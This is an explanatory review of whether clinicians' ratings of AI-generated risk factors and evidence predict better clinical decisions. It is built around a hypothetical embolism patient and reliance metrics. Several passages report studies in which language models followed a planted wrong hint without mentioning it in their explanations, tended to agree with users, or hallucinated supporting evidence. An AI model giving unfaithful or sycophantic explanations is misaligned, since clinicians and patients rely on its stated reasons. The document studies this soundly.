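# Do clinicians' ratings of AI-generated risk factors and evidence predict better decisions?

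## What clinicians are asked to rate, and what usefulness means

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that advise doctors and nurses about a particular patient, for example by estimating the chance that the patient has a disease. Many systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) also give reasons for the estimate, such as the patient's risk factors, sentences from the medical record or references to published research. Developers usually test these reasons by asking clinicians how accurate, relevant or useful they are.

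Good ratings do not dependably predict better decisions. A clinician with the record open can catch a false or irrelevant reason, so ratings provide some information about the quality of the output, but much less about whether clinicians who read it will decide correctly more often.

### One patient and four risk factors

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath twelve days after a hip replacement. Her doctor thinks pneumonia is the most likely cause but has ordered a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of broken-down blood clots. An AI system estimates her chance of pulmonary embolism at 24%, compared with 9% for the average patient evaluated for it.

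A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot, typically from a deep vein in the leg or pelvis, lodged in an artery of the lung. About 470,000 people a year enter US hospitals with one, and roughly one in five high-risk patients die, according to the American College of Cardiology's press release *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026). The symptoms resemble those of many other conditions.

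Under its estimate the system lists four AI-generated risk factors, meaning features of the patient that it names as raising or lowering the chance of the condition. Each comes with supporting evidence, here a passage from her notes:

- Recent major surgery: "right total hip replacement", twelve days ago.
- Previous eye surgery: "left cataract extraction", 2019.
- Previous deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein: "DVT left leg", from a clinic letter of 2021.
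- Rapid heartbeat: "HR 112", from today's triage note.

The clinic letter in full reads "?DVT left leg, ultrasound negative". Her doctors suspected a clot in 2021 and ruled it out.

The system's language model reads the notes and passes diagnoses and operations to a risk model, which combines them with the day's test orders to compute the 24%. The language model then writes the list of reasons from the notes, without using the calculation. The risk model has no input for heart rate, and a good part of its estimate came from the doctor's own D-dimer order, which is not on the list.

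| Risk factor on the screen | Record accuracy | Relevance | Specialist alignment | Model fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | True | Bears on embolism | A specialist would name it | The model used it |
| Cataract surgery | True | Does not bear on it | A specialist would leave it out | The model used it |
| Previous clot | False | Would matter if true | A specialist who believed it would name it | The model used it |
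| Heart rate of 112 | True | Bears on embolism | A specialist would name it | The model did not use it |

Record accuracy is whether the AI's statements about the patient match the record. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) describe a real error like the misread clinic letter, in which a language model reported a bleeding colon lesion in a patient whose report said the lesion was no longer there. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that its source does not support.

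An error of this kind can matter. Doctors often estimate the chance of embolism with the Wells score, a points checklist set out by Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*. Surgery in the previous four weeks earns 1.5 points, a heart rate above 100 earns 1.5, and a previous clot earns 1.5. The patient's true total is 3.0, and the false clot lifts it to 4.5. On the two-level version of the score, anything above 4 counts as "PE likely", and a doctor who reads that as a high probability would send her straight for a scan without waiting for the blood test. (On the three-level version both totals fall in the moderate band, so the error would change nothing.)

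A true statement is relevant if it bears on the condition or decision in question. The cataract operation is not relevant because it was minor and happened years ago. A relevant fact can still give the clinician nothing to do. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long hospital stay, which is associated with a higher risk of deterioration but which no doctor can act on.

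Specialist alignment, often called plausibility in the research literature, is how closely the AI's reasons match those a specialist would give. It overlaps with relevance but is not the same. He, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of postoperative pulmonary embolism*, built a risk model from 3,494 surgical patients. The length of the operation and the level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, influenced its predictions most, and the Wells score includes neither. A lung specialist might mark down a list headed by C-reactive protein even if it is informative. But the specialist might be right to do so, because only 48 of the patients had an embolism and a ranking based on so few cases could easily change. Specialists also disagree with each other, which is why Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to scoring explanations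 against a single human reference.

Model fidelity, which computer scientists usually call faithfulness, is whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the prediction. The heart rate lacks only this property. The hidden role of the D-dimer order is a realistic fault too. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The data included demographics, admission details and first-day charges for tests, drugs and procedures, but no test results. Their model for death in hospital ranked a patient who died above one who survived 89% of the time, compared with 95% for a published model with access to the full record. Much of what such models detect may therefore be the suspicion that clinicians have already expressed in their orders.

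### Why fidelity is invisible from the bedside

The doctor can check record accuracy by reading the full 2021 letter, since the excerpt on the screen would mislead her on its own. She can check relevance against medical knowledge, and alignment against her own reasoning or a specialist's. She doesn't need access to the risk model for any of these checks.

The clinician can check that the heart rate is correct, that it matters, and that a specialist would mention it. She can't see the fault, which is an input missing from the software. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could tell whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people to judge an explanation therefore measures its plausibility.

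Better performance by users does not establish fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

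Researchers test fidelity by changing the input and running the model again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three language models from 2025 and had each model quote the phrase behind every step of its reasoning. When they blanked out the quoted phrases one at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. That figure probably understates fidelity, because a model that uses three phrases pointing to the same diagnosis may keep its answer when it loses one.

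Their test with planted hints leaves less room for other explanations. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The hint almost never appeared in the explanations from two of the three models, and it appeared in about half of those from the third, Claude. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer with how much weight the explanation gives it. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored a moderate 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77, and two newer models scored lower.

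Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise these tests because a language model may answer from memory once the evidence is removed, and because trivial changes in wording or punctuation can alter its answer. Even so, the tests measure the model's behaviour, which a panel's ratings do not.

### How systems produce their reasons

How the system made the explanation also affects what a clinician can check. For risk models that work on coded data, the usual method is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced. SHAP gives each input an importance value for one particular prediction. It calculates how much the prediction changes when that input is added to the others, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. The values add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. For the invented patient, the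 difference is 15 percentage points, and a SHAP chart might assign 6 to the D-dimer order, 5 to the hip replacement, 3 to the supposed clot and 1 to the cataract operation.

Such a chart would have shown the D-dimer order and omitted the heart rate. In *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for risk stratification*, Li, Qin and Xu (2026) applied SHAP to a model for suspected embolism, using one plot to summarise all patients and another to break down a single patient's risk. Because SHAP values come from the model itself, there is a reason to consider them faithful to it that does not apply to a separately written list. But they describe correlations the model has learned and, as Brankovic and colleagues warn, do not establish causes.

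Other systems show evidence from the record, either copied word for word or written by a language model. McInerney and colleagues asked a language model, for each note, whether the patient was at risk of a given condition and, if so, what the evidence was. A smaller model scored each snippet of evidence and averaged the scores into a risk estimate. The system first showed the snippets that moved the estimate furthest from the base rate. The averaging makes each snippet's share of the prediction explicit, so fidelity at that step is built in. A snippet can still be false, as with the invented patient's clot, which the risk model did use.

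For literature citations, a search component typically finds guidelines or papers that match the question, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. The clinician then has to check whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it applies to this patient. In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), three groups of clinicians rated citation reliability between 4.28 and 4.75 out of 5 on average. Even a sound citation, such as the embolism guideline for the claim that a previous clot raises the risk, cannot confirm that this woman had a previous clot.

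Finally, a language model can explain its own answer in free text. It generates the explanation word by word, just as it generates the answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has no access to the internal computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. They call such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", but still see a use for them as arguments that a decision-maker can examine and reject.

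### From rated usefulness to patient outcome

Rated usefulness is a clinician's opinion, usually on a scale, of how much the output helps. It can combine several judgments, including whether the information is new. The doctor might give the hip replacement a low mark because she already knew about it, even though it is true, relevant, aligned and faithful. She might give the false clot a high mark because it was news to her. Brankovic and colleagues recommend separate scales for relevance, coherence with clinical reasoning and actionability, and consider a combined score meaningful only as a general impression of usability. Ratings also depend on what is being rated. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians gave an interactive list of risk factors an average of 81.25, while the overall score was 63.91, which counts as marginally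 acceptable.

Clinicians may like an explanation that does not change their decisions, and McInerney and colleagues say that its rated usefulness may not matter in that case. They therefore asked clinicians to estimate the likelihood of each diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and asked afterwards whether the evidence had changed that estimate. This measures whether clinicians changed their minds, in either direction. Agreement with the AI is a different measure, because it includes cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer unaided.

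Decision benefit is the measured improvement in the correctness of clinicians' decisions when they see the AI's output. It can be much smaller than the increase in their agreement with the AI. In a hypothetical example, doctors judge whether each of 100 patients has an embolism, and a later scan shows whether they were right. Without the AI's output, the doctors are right about 70 patients and agree with the AI about 68. After seeing the AI's answers and reasons, they switch to its answer in 21 cases, 12 times from wrong to right and 9 times from right to wrong. Agreement therefore rises from 68 to 89, while the number of correct decisions rises only from 70 to 73.

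A questionnaire measures rated usefulness directly. Clinicians can also report whether they changed their minds or followed the AI, though a record of their answers before and after seeing its output is better evidence than their recollection. A questionnaire cannot measure decision benefit, which requires a standard of correctness and a comparison with decisions made without the output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that all 36 clinicians who answered the survey in the AI group said the tool, AI Consult, improved the quality of care. The evidence of decision benefit comes from the study's comparison of treatment errors, which found a lower rate among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

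Patient outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as a missed clot, a bleed caused by unnecessary blood thinners, recovery or death. A decision can improve or worsen without changing the outcome. If the false clot sends the invented patient straight to the scanner, she may be no worse off, because surgery itself raises D-dimer, so she could have tested positive and been sent there anyway. He et al. put the test's specificity after an operation below 30%, which means more than seven in ten patients without an embolism test positive.

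Embolism researchers already judge diagnostic rules by outcome. They follow the patients a rule has cleared and count the clots that appear within three months. Creager and colleagues give 2% as the accepted limit for missed cases. They cite a study of 3,346 patients that tested an age-adjusted D-dimer threshold. Among the older patients cleared only by the adjusted threshold, 0.3% turned out to have a clot.

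## Why a high rating need not lead to a better decision

### Evidence and the threshold for action

The doctor treating the woman with the new hip puts the chance of embolism at 20% before reading the AI's output. The doctor has to decide whether to start a blood thinner now or wait for the tests. Blood thinners can cause bleeding at a fresh surgical wound, so suppose she will start one now only if she thinks the chance of embolism is above 50%.

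A threshold like this comes from weighing the harms of acting against the harms of waiting. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and leaving the patient alone is worth something in between, say 0.5. A doctor who wants the best average result should do the biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

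A finding's likelihood ratio determines how far it moves the estimate. The ratio is how many times more often the finding occurs in patients with an embolism than in similar patients without one. Multiplying the odds of an embolism before the finding by this ratio gives the new odds. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Suppose the doctor has not yet noticed two facts in the notes. One is a heart rate of 112, which has a ratio of only 1.1 because pneumonia also makes the heart race. The other is a nurse's remark that the left calf is newly swollen, which has a ratio of 6. (Both ratios are invented.) The heart rate alone would raise the odds to 0.275, a chance of about 22%, and the doctor would keep waiting. The swollen calf alone would raise them to 1.5, a chance of 60%, and she would start treatment.

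A panel of clinicians could give both facts the top rating, since both are true and both bear on embolism. But at a prior of 20% and a threshold of 50%, a single fact needs a likelihood ratio of more than 4 to change the decision. The heart rate alone would be enough for a patient already at 48%, while even the swollen calf would raise a patient at 5% only to 24%. The value of a fact therefore depends on how close the patient is to the threshold, which a relevance score does not measure.

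Weak evidence can matter when combined with other evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough alone to justify treatment, but the two together may be. A panel that scores risk factors one at a time would miss this combined effect.

### What the doctor already knows

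The hip replacement is probably the strongest item on the AI's list, but it should not change the doctor's estimate. The doctor already accounted for the operation when she arrived at 20%, because she compared this woman with other recent surgical patients. Its likelihood ratio for her is therefore now 1. A specialist would certainly name the operation, so it would still score well for specialist alignment. Rewarding a system for naming what a specialist would name may therefore favour the facts that a competent doctor is least likely to need.

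Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If an explanation is computed only from the patient's data and the AI's prediction, a perfectly rational reader who already has both gains nothing from it, because it can only repeat or summarise them. It can therefore help only readers who fall short of that ideal, such as a busy doctor who has not opened the nurse's note.

They also estimated how much results could improve, using hospital records and chest X-rays with a threshold of 50%. Ideal use of the patient data improved the average result by roughly 25% over knowing only how common the disease was. Four types of explanation, taken alone, carried much less information than the patient data, so a doctor would still have had to find most of the useful information in the data herself. Examples of similar patients carried more information than SHAP or LIME, two methods that score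 the inputs.

Repeating known evidence can also do harm. The AI's estimate of 24% is based partly on the D-dimer test that the doctor ordered because she suspected a clot. If she treats the estimate as an independent second opinion, she counts her own suspicion twice. Suppose she had also arrived at 24% from the same facts. Because the average for patients evaluated for embolism is 9%, two independent estimates of 24% would combine to just over 50%, and she would start the blood thinner without having learned anything new.

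Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and model it mathematically. In their model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the doctor's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. With little overlap between what the doctor and the AI know, doctors gain from the AI even though they combine the evidence imperfectly. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a considerably stronger one improves them. With high overlap, a doctor assisted by the AI never outperforms the better of the two working alone.

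These results depend on the assumption that people ignore the overlap completely. However, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that new information matters. In its crowdsourced experiment, people's decisions improved more with an AI model that had more information they lacked.

### Counting the decisions gained and lost

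The threshold argument concerns one patient. To find out whether an AI system helps over many patients, researchers need to count the wrong decisions it corrects and the right ones it overturns.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and decides again. The researchers exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who keeps the shared answer might be relying on the AI or on their own judgment. They calculate two rates from the remaining cases. Adoption of correct advice is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is correct. Resistance to wrong advice is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

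Decision benefit follows from these rates and from how often each situation arises:

**decision benefit = p1 × adoption − p2 × (1 − resistance)**

Here p1 is the share of all cases in which the clinician is wrong and the AI is right, and p2 is the share in which the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. The first term counts corrected errors, and the second counts right answers that the AI overturned.

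The formula is simple bookkeeping, but it holds only under certain conditions:

- Every case has one correct answer, and the researchers know it.
- The clinician's first answer is the one she would have given without the AI, and she changes it only because of the AI's output. A second look at the case might change some answers anyway, so a careful study needs a comparison group that looks twice without the AI.
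- No answers change between right and wrong when the clinician and the AI agree at the start. This can fail if the displayed evidence makes a doctor realise that both were wrong.
- All mistakes count equally.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that people can form their own view of each case and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding, which a doctor in a hurry may not do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review that lists this pair of rates among three main approaches, found only limited research on whether any of the three is valid across fields.

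In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, clinicians working alone are right in 700 and the AI is right in 840. Only the AI is right in 200 cases, and only the clinician is right in 60. A hospital is choosing between a cautious and a persuasive style of explanation.

| Explanation | Adoption | Resistance | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.90 | 100 | 6 | 94 |
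| Persuasive | 0.65 | 0.40 | 130 | 36 | 94 |

The net gain is the same for both styles, but clinicians abandon six times as many right answers with the persuasive one. If abandoning a right answer does twice as much harm as leaving an error uncorrected, because doctors then send home patients whose clots they had spotted, the net gain weighted for harm is 88 for the cautious style and 58 for the persuasive one.

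Clinicians might well rate the persuasive style higher. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe the AI and how often they followed its advice. Following advice more often leads people to correct more of their errors but also to abandon more of their right answers, so the correlation does not show which increase was larger. People in the study who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more.

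### What experiments find about the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time.

Highlighting raised adoption of correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result. Resistance fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points without it, so explanations can help. But average trust in the AI was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed the improvement.

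Other experiments found less favourable patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the trade-off shown in the table above: explanations that included examples led to higher adoption than explanations that only listed features, but to lower resistance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice.

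Explanations seem to have a small average effect on decision quality across the field. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. Explanations did not significantly improve decision quality in that analysis. Researchers still have to measure the two rates in physicians, since these findings don't establish them.

### How a more accurate AI changes the result

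Which explanation is better also depends on the AI. In the next table, only the AI changes. The clinicians still get 700 of 1,000 cases right on their own, and the rates of adoption and resistance stay the same.

| Cases the AI gets right | Clinician wrong, AI right | Clinician right, AI wrong | Net gain, cautious | Net gain, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 120 | 140 | 46 | −6 |
| 840 | 200 | 60 | 94 | 94 |
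| 920 | 240 | 20 | 118 | 144 |

Clinicians make slightly worse decisions when given the weakest AI with the persuasive explanation than when given no AI. The persuasive explanation is clearly the better choice with the strongest AI, because that AI gives few wrong answers that clinicians could be persuaded to accept.

The rates would probably not stay fixed in practice. Clinicians who have seen an AI succeed for months may check it less, and the errors that remain in a very good system may be harder to spot. The gain also depends on which errors the AI learns to avoid. If the middle system learns to avoid 40 of the 60 errors that clinicians already catch, and nothing else changes, it gets 40 more cases right, but the gain with the cautious explanation rises only from 94 to 98.

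With a strong system, as in the bottom row, a clinician who simply copied the AI would gain 220 correct decisions, far more than with either explanation. Amin and colleagues also find in their model that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the person it assists.

### The dispute over specialist alignment

Developers often judge AI explanations by their plausibility, meaning how well they align with specialists' views. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers proposing new methods for explainable AI (XAI). Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

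There are fairly intuitive reasons to favour explanations that clinicians find plausible. Explanations in familiar terms are easier to understand, and a model that relies on the tumour in a brain scan has probably learned something more dependable than one that relies on the edge of the picture. Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to use the features specialists use can improve its predictions. They object to choosing an explanation method for its plausibility when the model stays the same, because the more plausible method makes all of the model's answers look better, including the wrong ones.

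They support this with a theorem. If clinicians accept advice more often when its explanation is plausible, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the advice is correct, then the clinician and the AI together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

If clinicians accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, *a*, then adoption is *a*, resistance is 1 − *a*, and the formula for decision benefit becomes *a* × (p1 − p2), where p1 − p2 is the AI's accuracy minus the clinicians' own. A more plausible explanation then only makes clinicians' decisions more like the AI's. With the middle AI, the benefit is *a* × 140 cases, so clinicians can gain at most 140, by accepting all of its advice.

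This result is narrower than it may seem, because an increase from 700 to 840 correct decisions would greatly benefit patients even if the clinicians contributed nothing to it. Jin and colleagues reply that the hospital could then have used the AI without any explanation, and that trust gained through plausible reasons for wrong answers leaves people open to manipulation. Their first point is right about the value of the explanation, but using the AI without one doesn't help a hospital whose clinicians won't follow an unexplained AI, or which cannot let the AI decide alone.

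To do better than the AI alone, clinicians must reject more wrong answers than right ones. If they initially disagree with 60 wrong answers and 200 right ones, and reject 90% of the wrong answers, they must also accept more than 73% of the right ones.

Jin and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons classified brain tumours on MRI scans as high or low grade. The doctors saw the AI's answer with a heatmap of the image regions behind it, and scored how well the heatmap matched their own judgment. The average score was 6.45 out of 10 when the doctor's final answer agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it did not. This fits the idea that doctors are more likely to accept an AI's answer when its explanation seems plausible, and the difference remained after adjusting for how easy each scan was. But many of the doctors who agreed with the AI would have given the same answer anyway,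 and a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong may mark down its heatmap for that reason.

### Can implausible reasons expose errors?

A good argument for plausibility is that a strange reason from the AI warns the doctor that its answer may be wrong. For example, a doctor who saw an AI justify a high risk of embolism by citing a cataract operation would be right to question the rest of the calculation.

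Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary highlighting system that helps its users in this way. They argue that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct answers, however weak, will help users in the same way.

We can use the earlier numbers to estimate how much this might help. Suppose the AI's reasons look implausible for 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and clinicians reject exactly the advice that looks implausible. Adoption is then 0.80 and resistance 0.70. With the middle AI, the clinicians correct 160 errors and lose 18 right answers, a net gain of 142. Rejecting the same amount of advice at random would have gained them about 96, so Jacovi and Goldberg are right that the correlation helps. But the clinicians would have gained almost as much, 140, by copying the AI. With the strongest AI, they would gain 186 at the same rates of adoption and resistance,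 compared with 220 from copying, because most of the advice they rejected would have been correct.

Real explanations may not give even this much warning. Jin and colleagues report that in their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, plausibility did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. In their earlier work on grading brain tumours, 16 explanation methods showed correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions, which suggests a weak signal that might be useful.

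They also found that methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of probably wrong answers. This follows partly from the definition, since raising every plausibility score makes more explanations of wrong answers count as plausible. But a hospital that chooses the method its panel likes best would still get more misleading explanations.

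Doctors may be less likely to notice a problem from a language model's explanation than from a heatmap. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers train these models to produce coherent and helpful text, and that the models tend to agree with users. They cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. If an explanation is written separately from the prediction, like the list for the woman with the new hip, it could leave out the cataract operation and give the doctor no reason to be suspicious.

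A strange explanation is also hard to interpret. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) notes that the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the method that produced the explanation, and that the explanation alone does not show which. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly will look implausible and receive a lower rating for it. A panel that rewards plausibility would therefore give low ratings to explanations that could expose the model's errors.

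Finally, the doctor has to act on the warning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues would discourage developers from showing users model-written reasons, but the evidence they cite is mixed. In experiments on skin disease, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

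Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions they support, in experiments that measure accuracy, workload and harmful overrides. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that doctors treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh. The woman's heart rate played no part in the AI's calculation, but it is a fact about her that the doctor can safely use. The doctor just can't treat it as a reason to believe the 24% prediction. Deciding how far to trust the prediction requires a faithful explanation, but a doctor who uses the facts directly relies on the accuracy of the record instead.

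### What would make a rating a good substitute

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome patients care about because they are quicker or cheaper to obtain. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes. A treatment can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

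The irregular heartbeats predicted death, but reducing them with those drugs did not prevent it. Ratings could likewise predict correct decisions without higher ratings leading to better ones. Clinicians may give high ratings in the cases they decide correctly only because easy cases produce both sensible explanations and right answers. Changing the explanation to earn a higher rating might then not improve decisions in difficult cases.

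To show that ratings can replace measurements of decision benefit, researchers would need to run a series of randomised comparisons between versions of an explanation, recording both the ratings and the correctness of decisions. Larger increases in ratings would have to go with larger increases in correct decisions. The raters would also need to see cases in which the AI is wrong, without being told which they are, because researchers can't learn whether clinicians resist incorrect predictions by showing them only correct ones. Noise in the ratings would make a relationship between ratings and decisions harder to detect.

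Even a relationship established this way might not hold for a different model. Suppose clinicians reliably rate the persuasive explanation in the tables above higher. That explanation would be the better one with the AI that gets 920 cases right, but with the AI that gets 680 right, clinicians who saw it would make more mistakes than they would without any AI.

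## Studies in which clinicians only rate the output

In the most common kind of study, a few clinicians score a sample of an AI system's outputs, and the researchers don't record any decisions. These studies need little more than the outputs, a scale and some hours of the clinicians' time, so researchers can run them long before the system is used on a ward.

### An early panel of radiologists

Radiologists often read a scan knowing little about the patient because they don't have time to search the long notes. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) had a language model search the electronic health record (EHR) for the radiologist. McInerney and colleagues later built their risk-prediction system on the same retrieval method.

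The radiologist names a suspected diagnosis. The software then gives the model each of the patient's notes and asks whether the patient is at risk of the condition, yes or no. If the model answers yes, the software uses a second prompt to ask why. It uses a similar pair of prompts to check for signs that the patient already has the condition.

Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt worked badly. The researchers took 40 notes and asked two models about conditions that the patients did not have. With a single prompt, Flan-T5 said no for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. With two separate prompts, both models said no for all 40. Requiring reasons along with the answer seems to make a model more likely to produce evidence for a condition the patient doesn't have.

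Three radiologists with 8 to 25 years of experience then judged the output for 16 combinations of patient and diagnosis. Half of the combinations came from a Boston emergency department and half from a public database of intensive-care patients. The radiologists had to imagine reading the patient's scan and already suspecting the diagnosis. For each snippet of evidence, they first checked whether the note supported it, reading the whole note if the sentences highlighted by the software were not enough to tell. They marked unsupported snippets as hallucinations and graded the rest for relevance.

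| Grade | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Not Useful | Irrelevant to the diagnosis | Risk of endocarditis, for small vessel disease of the brain |
| Weak Correlation | A plausible but weak link | A motorcycle accident, for air inside the skull |
| Partially Useful | Only some of the reasons are relevant | Seizures listed beside radiation treatment, for tissue damage from cancer therapy |
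| Useful | Relevant, and may inform the diagnosis | A calcified clot in a brain artery, for a stroke |
| Very Useful | Clearly relevant, and would likely inform the diagnosis | Recent brain surgery and blood thinners, for bleeding in the skull |

The radiologists found 59.0% of Mistral-Instruct's evidence useful for the Boston patients and 47.7% for the intensive-care patients. Flan-T5 scored 48.4% and 41.5%. An older search method, which retrieved the 20 sentences most similar to a list of risk factors, scored 39.7% and 34.4%. Both language models did better than the older method, but about half of their evidence was still of little or no use. On average, 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's was hallucinated.

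Some of the hallucinations described what a radiologist would want to know. Mistral-Instruct generated a false history of tissue damage from cancer therapy for a patient whose doctors might suspect that condition. A panel that scored relevance without opening the notes could have given this snippet the top grade. The check against the record is probably the most valuable part of the study. It also led Ahsan and colleagues to propose withholding low-confidence output, because both models' confidence was much lower for hallucinations than for genuine evidence.

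The top two grades of usefulness on this scale describe what the evidence "may" or "would likely" do to a diagnosis, so a radiologist who chooses one of them is predicting the evidence's effect. Nobody recorded whether the evidence changed a diagnosis, or whether any changed diagnosis was correct.

In one case the older search method did better than the language models. The suspected diagnosis was demyelination, a loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres, which can look like a tumour on a scan. The older method found sentences in a pathology report that indicated the patient had a tumour. The language models were prompted only for risks and signs of the suspected condition. A system can score well for supporting evidence while leaving out evidence that would correct a mistaken diagnosis.

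### What more recent panels scored

Rating each quality separately can reveal a weakness that a single score would hide. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure to predict death within a year and help clinicians choose between home care and hospital care. A language model, GPT-4.1, then answered four questions about each patient. One clinician, who had helped develop the method, gave the answers for 10 synthetic patients scores from 1 to 5.

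| Question | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the risk prediction? | 4.70 | 4.20 |
| What do the cost curves mean for this patient? | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| How can the uncertainty be reduced? | 3.60 | 2.30 |
| How can future risks be mitigated? | 2.60 | 1.70 |

The system was good at describing its own uncertainty but bad at giving advice. The reviewer called its advice on future risks unrealistic and frequently ungrounded. The average of all eight scores is a mediocre 3.15, which doesn't show this difference.

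Two outside specialists, one in emergency medicine and one in cardiology, reviewed the same 10 patients as prospective users and were much more positive. They found the guidance helpful for assessing future risk and had little concern that it departed from accepted practice. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first reviewer had inside knowledge of the method and answered different questions. But a developer who had collected only the users' opinions would have missed the problem. The users also reported that the tool did not give them false reassurance, but this is hard for doctors to judge because those who are falsely reassured don't know it.

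Synthetic patients also have no real outcomes, so nobody can check whether a prediction about them was right. One of the 10 was an 86-year-old man with an oxygen saturation of 85%, which is dangerously low. The risk model gave him a 10% chance of dying within a year, and GPT-4.1 judged the resulting "low risk" label reliable.

Other studies combine several qualities into one scale. In *LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (Yang, Men and colleagues, 2025), three cardiologists reviewed 20 cases and gave the system an average score of 4.3 out of 5. A score of 1 meant "clinically irrelevant or misleading", and a 5 meant accurate, insightful and actionable.

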